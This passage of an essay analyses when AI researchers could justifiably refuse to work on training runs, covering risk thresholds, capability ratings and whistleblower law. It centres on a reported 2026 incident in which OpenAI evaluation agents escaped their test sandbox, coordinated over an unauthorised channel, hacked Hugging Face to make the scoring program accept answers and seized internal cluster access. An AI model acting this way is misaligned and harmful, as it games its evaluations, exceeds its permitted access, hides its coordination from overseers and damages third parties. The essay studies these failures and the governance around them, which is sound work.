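| 60 | 1% | 5% |
| 70 | 11% | 20% |
| 75 | 27% | 34% |

A researcher whose limit is 15 per cent would join the run with an expected score of 70 if the standard deviation were 8, and refuse if it were 12. The expected score is the same in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on how accurate the researcher thinks the forecast is. This gives the company a reason to improve its forecasts, but also to exaggerate their accuracy. Four past errors are too few to show which standard deviation is right, particularly if they come from runs that used different training methods.

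The normal distribution may also understate the chance of a large surprise. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the old trend holds, with an expected score of 70, and a 10 per cent chance of a jump that raises the expected score to 85. With a standard deviation of 8 in both cases, the chance of reaching 80 is about 17 per cent (0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.73). It would be about 11 per cent if the old trend were certain to hold, so the possible jump would lead the researcher with a 15 per cent limit to refuse.

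Unlike a fixed limit on training compute, this rule is based on the model's likely capabilities. It is also more exact than refusing whenever experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of danger, the wording in the 2024 American biosecurity policy. But the exactness can mislead, because the score of 80 is only a proxy for the ability to cause harm. A researcher who doubts the test should set a lower threshold.

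### Who sets the acceptable chance

Researchers can't decide from a forecast alone whether an 11 per cent chance is too high. They also have to judge how much worse it is to help build a dangerous model than to refuse to work on a harmless one. If they consider it nine times as bad, they should refuse when the chance is above 10 per cent (1 / (1 + 9)). The limit is 20 per cent if they consider it four times as bad, and 1 per cent if they consider it 99 times as bad.

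Even if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people, an engineer's limit may not need to be close to zero. One engineer's refusal may not stop the model, so it may prevent only a small part of the harm, and the engineer could lose a job in which they would have improved the model's safeguards. But an engineer who does not want to help build such a model, whatever the consequences of refusing, could reasonably choose a very low limit.

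A limit on the risk of a single run also allows a larger risk over a career. An engineer who joins five runs, each with an 11 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, has about a 44 per cent chance of helping to cross it at least once, if the runs are independent (1 − 0.89^5). To keep the combined chance at 11 per cent over five runs, they would have to refuse any run with a chance above about 2.3 per cent. Forecasts may not be accurate enough to tell 2 per cent from 5, so a limit this low can in practice mean refusing almost every large run.

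If researchers each set their own limit, they will refuse at different forecasts. With a forecast of 11 per cent, colleagues with limits of 5 and 10 per cent would refuse while one with a limit of 30 per cent carried on, and managers could give that person the work. A team that wants its refusal to have an effect needs to agree on one limit, and should do so before it sees a forecast, because afterwards people who want to join the run will be tempted to argue for a limit just above the predicted chance.

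The employer could set the limit, and it has the most data for making the forecast. But it earns money from the finished model, while much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Those people have the strongest claim to a say in the limit, which is a reason for a government or another public body to set it. An official limit would also apply to rival companies, so a careful company would not put itself at a disadvantage by following it.

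Until such a limit exists, researchers could borrow one from the design of safety trials. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that a trial have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fivefold increase in people's ability to cause harm, which leaves at most a 5 per cent chance of missing it. That figure describes how reliable a test is, not how likely a planned model is to be dangerous, so it does not settle what risk is acceptable. It could still give a team a starting point, and members who think 5 per cent is too strict or too lenient would have to propose another number.

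## Who declares a threshold crossed and what researchers can see

A researcher who plans to refuse work once a model crosses a threshold depends on someone to declare that it has. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, outside experts concluded that the models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not answer when a reporter asked whether it agreed. Its later summary of the incident includes no rating for the model that did most of the damage.

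### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym hacking tasks to measure what several models could do, and had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test. Between 8 and 13 July, agents (copies of the models working on their own) escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Two of the models took part in the intrusion, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

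METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request. As Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the scoring program accept those answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

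OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that nobody had identified the model when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff to the agents, and the company admitted responsibility on 21 July.

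In late May, one team had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June also failed to stop the evaluation. An engineer who had promised to stop work if a model escaped its test environment could have acted in May only if they belonged to that team or heard from it.

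### Whether the models met the Critical definition

Four days after OpenAI's admission, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed, based on a plain reading of the text. OpenAI's spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report, but did not address the rating.

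On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) promised that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee would consider the incident under the Preparedness Framework once it had completed its review. On 7 August, OpenAI confirmed that it had rated Sol as High. In September, it rated Astra as Critical and said Astra was the first model to receive that rating, so the internal model had not been rated Critical.

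A model can meet the Critical definition in OpenAI's framework in either of two ways. The table lists both clause by clause, following the framework's wording.

| Wording | Evidence that the models met it | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **First way:** "functional zero-day exploits" (working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) | OpenAI reported several, against its own network and Hugging Face. | Very little |
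| "of all severity levels" | The agents took full control of a server. | They may not have exploited a new flaw of the most severe kind. |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | They got through OpenAI's isolation and into a live commercial service. | Two organisations may not count as "many", and a site for sharing AI models is not a power grid. |
| "without human intervention" | No person directed the attack. | Staff set the task, reduced the refusals and supplied a very large computing budget. |
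| **Second way:** "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" | OpenAI wrote that advanced models could now find novel ways to attack real systems. | Part of the attack relied on login details that were already public. |
| "against hardened targets" | OpenAI had described its test environment as highly isolated. | The framework does not define "hardened". |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | The agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves. | OpenAI's report omitted the prompt, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance it contained. |

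There is strong evidence that the model acted without human intervention. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the model "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". If setting a task counted as intervention, no model in a test could meet the definition.

Johnston himself pointed out that the meaning of "all severity levels" could be disputed. It might require a model to exploit the most serious class of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. On a stricter reading, a model would have to demonstrate an attack at every level of severity to reach Critical. But the phrase appears only in the first part of the definition. Even if the models failed that part, they could still have met the second, which doesn't require a particular severity or "many" targets.

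OpenAI's decision about Astra suggests that it does not read the first part of the definition very strictly. Besides automated tests, it relied on expert assessments against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. In its short explanation of the rating, OpenAI mentioned unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" but left out severity, although the same post quoted the full definition. If those assessments could support a Critical rating, the number of targets in July is a weak reason to withhold that rating from the internal model. A better reason would be that Hugging Face was easier to attack than the browser or the operating system, but the definition includes no way to measure that.

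The framework also weakens the argument that Hugging Face was not critical enough. Its description of the harm a Critical model could do lists "OpenAI infrastructure" alongside military and industrial systems, and the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Hundreds of agents from two models shared discoveries and divided the work, which OpenAI believes made them far more capable than any agent working alone. OpenAI could argue that the definition describes only what one model can do. But the framework tells testers to match what a capable attacker could get out of a model, and such an attacker could also run hundreds of copies, so a test that excluded teamwork would understate the danger.

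The argument for rating Sol Critical is much weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July while the intrusion was under way, reported that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. In OpenAI's tests on two browsers, Sol produced parts of an attack but never a full one. Irregular saw Sol exploit unknown flaws in mobile operating systems and databases, but also found clear limits against hardened targets. During the intrusion, Sol's agents repeated an attack and copied some private data, while the internal model drove the main breach. OpenAI could therefore reasonably have kept Sol at High and rated the internal model Critical.

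OpenAI may never have had to rate the internal model, because the framework covers an internal agent only if it substantially advances the frontier. OpenAI described the model in July as "even more capable" than Sol and in August as "comparable in scale" to it. Those descriptions are compatible, but neither shows whether the advance was substantial. The framework leaves ambiguous cases to the Safety Advisory Group.

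OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, also supports the experts. It repeats the Critical definition for cyberattacks as "Tier 3" and adds examples, including self-directed campaigns and sustained operations without human intervention. The intrusion fits both. The framework records that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. OpenAI applied this standard to Astra two weeks later. It is hard to see how the company could have ruled out a Critical rating for the internal model.

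OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it, so a formal rating might have changed little about how it handled that model. The rating would have mattered more to a researcher who had promised to stop at a declared Critical finding. The outside experts gave their view 13 days before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra and 38 days before it confirmed Astra's rating. Researchers who don't want to depend on their employer's declaration could name an outside organisation in advance and stop when it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. That organisation would need good access. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 agent transcripts, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and June.

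### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Five months earlier, OpenAI and its critics had disagreed about which safeguards a declared threshold required. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had alleged that OpenAI skipped safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their work or hiding its abilities.

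OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

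The disagreement arises from where the framework places the words "in conjunction with". They appear in the column on risks, which says that a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The next column, on safeguards, requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a High model, without mentioning autonomy.

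The critics have the better reading of the text, since the requirement contains no exception. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because the safeguards address a danger that the framework associates with autonomy. But OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project argued that the company could not prove the model lacked it, and noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public tests of autonomous work. OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards if it had applied its rule for Astra, which requires them when it cannot rule out a capability.

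After the July intrusion, Johnston told Nolan that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The intrusion involved a different model from GPT-5.3-Codex, so it does not prove that OpenAI had been wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but had not extended this monitoring to the evaluations in which the intrusion began. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

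An engineer who had promised to work on High models only with the required safeguards would have faced this dispute in February. OpenAI had declared the threshold crossed, so the engineer knew the rating but could still have disagreed with management about whether the condition for refusing was met. The engineer would have avoided the problem by copying only the relevant safeguards into the personal rule, without the column on risks.

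### Who decides and what staff can see

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions under the Preparedness Framework, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

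The person who decides therefore also has to worry about revenue and competitors. That person could feel the same pressure Karnofsky described feeling at Anthropic to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. Companies do not always give in to this pressure, since OpenAI announced its unwelcome finding about Astra the day after reaching it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, plans for responding to a dangerous capability go to internal safety and compliance councils. At all three companies, the people who declare a threshold crossed work for the developer.

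Ordinary OpenAI staff have to ask for a summary of what the Safety Advisory Group saw and recommended. The framework sets no deadline for answering and does not oblige the company to tell staff when a model is close to a threshold. A pretraining engineer would have to know that a relevant test had taken place, ask about it, and receive an answer before doing the work they wanted to refuse. If the group had never assessed a model, there would be nothing to summarise. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to share summaries of its capability and safeguards reports with most staff without waiting for a request.

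The intrusion showed that access to test results isn't enough when the first sign of danger is an incident. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Ordinary engineers would have less need to refuse work on a run if those rules let them stop it. If only managers can stop it, an engineer can report a concern but must still decide whether to keep working while managers consider it.

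### Protection for reporting and for declining work

An employee who reports a danger has more legal protection than one who stops work because of it. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk involves harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

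Many of the people who might refuse work, perhaps including those who keep a pretraining run going, have no formal responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law covers a wider range of employees, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a capability can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law.

The same general law bars employers from retaliating against employees for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a statute or regulation. Outside that protection, most employees in California work "at will", so a company can usually dismiss someone who turns down an assigned task.

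SB 53 seems to offer a way to extend this protection, because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If OpenAI's framework required a halt and managers ordered an engineer to continue, the engineer could argue that the order would break state law. The Midas Project argued similarly about GPT-5.3-Codex, claiming that OpenAI's safety commitments had become legally binding. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fines for a violation could reach millions of dollars.

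That argument became harder to make in May 2026, when OpenAI named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the Californian law. This document contains the Critical definition for cyberattacks but allows continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. The promise to halt further development appears only in the Preparedness Framework. An engineer who refused to work on a Critical model could still accuse OpenAI of breaking its own policy, but would find it harder to show that the work was illegal.

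Suppose two OpenAI engineers believed in July that the internal model was Critical. One, who works on incident response, tells the attorney general that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger. SB 53 protects that engineer if the belief is reasonable, even if it is mistaken. The other tells a manager that they will not join the next training run. To claim protection, the second engineer would probably have to show that the run would violate a law, and a sincere belief that the model was dangerous would not be enough, even if correct.

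The companies' policies follow the same pattern. Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic provided for anonymous reports and promised to protect the people who made them from retaliation. Neither framework gives staff a right to refuse work on a model that has crossed a threshold. A company could easily add this right by promising to move employees who refuse to other work, at least if there were few of them.

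A proposed federal framework might not help much. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised it because its whistleblower protections depend on the term "severe risk", which the proposal does not define. A government centre would later develop methods for testing dangerous capabilities, together with the companies it would be evaluating. Under such a law, an employee would have to report a danger before knowing whether it counted as a severe risk.

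### What people gave as their reasons for leaving

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 7 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but had locked themselves into a race because they believed no rival would be as careful.

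The parts of Coxon's statement that Nolan quotes do not mention a capability threshold. Coxon warned of "self-improving superintelligence", the danger that Anthropic's research threshold is meant to detect, but his complaint was about the companies' conduct, which he could judge from inside them without waiting for a test. Anthropic did not disclose that it had met that threshold until 10 November, in the securities filing that Zinner reported.

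Two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Their agreement with Coxon shows that a belief about danger is not yet a criterion for refusing work, because people who share it can disagree about whether to leave, and it does not set a date for acting.

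Other objections have concerned how customers use AI, as with the former Google DeepMind employee who opposed contracts with ICE and the Google and OpenAI staff who supported limits on military uses. These objections don't depend on how capable a model is. Someone who opposes helping an agency carry out deportations can object to a simple file-sorting program as much as to a frontier model.

Workers can often tell when an employer has crossed a limit on how its product may be used. A contract names a customer, managers have to sign it, and the people who build the product usually learn what it is for. An engineer who has promised not to work for a particular agency can tell when the promise applies without knowing any test scores. However, the company can keep a contract secret, or permit "any lawful use" and leave staff to guess what the customer will do. An employee who works on a general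 model may also be unsure whether their work serves a particular customer.

A rule about use would not have given anyone a reason to refuse before the Hugging Face intrusion, because no customer had asked for the attack and OpenAI never meant to sell the model that led it. A researcher worried about such events could instead write a rule about test conditions, such as refusing to run hacking evaluations without live monitoring. Staff who set up the evaluation could have checked for live monitoring in July, whatever the model's rating.
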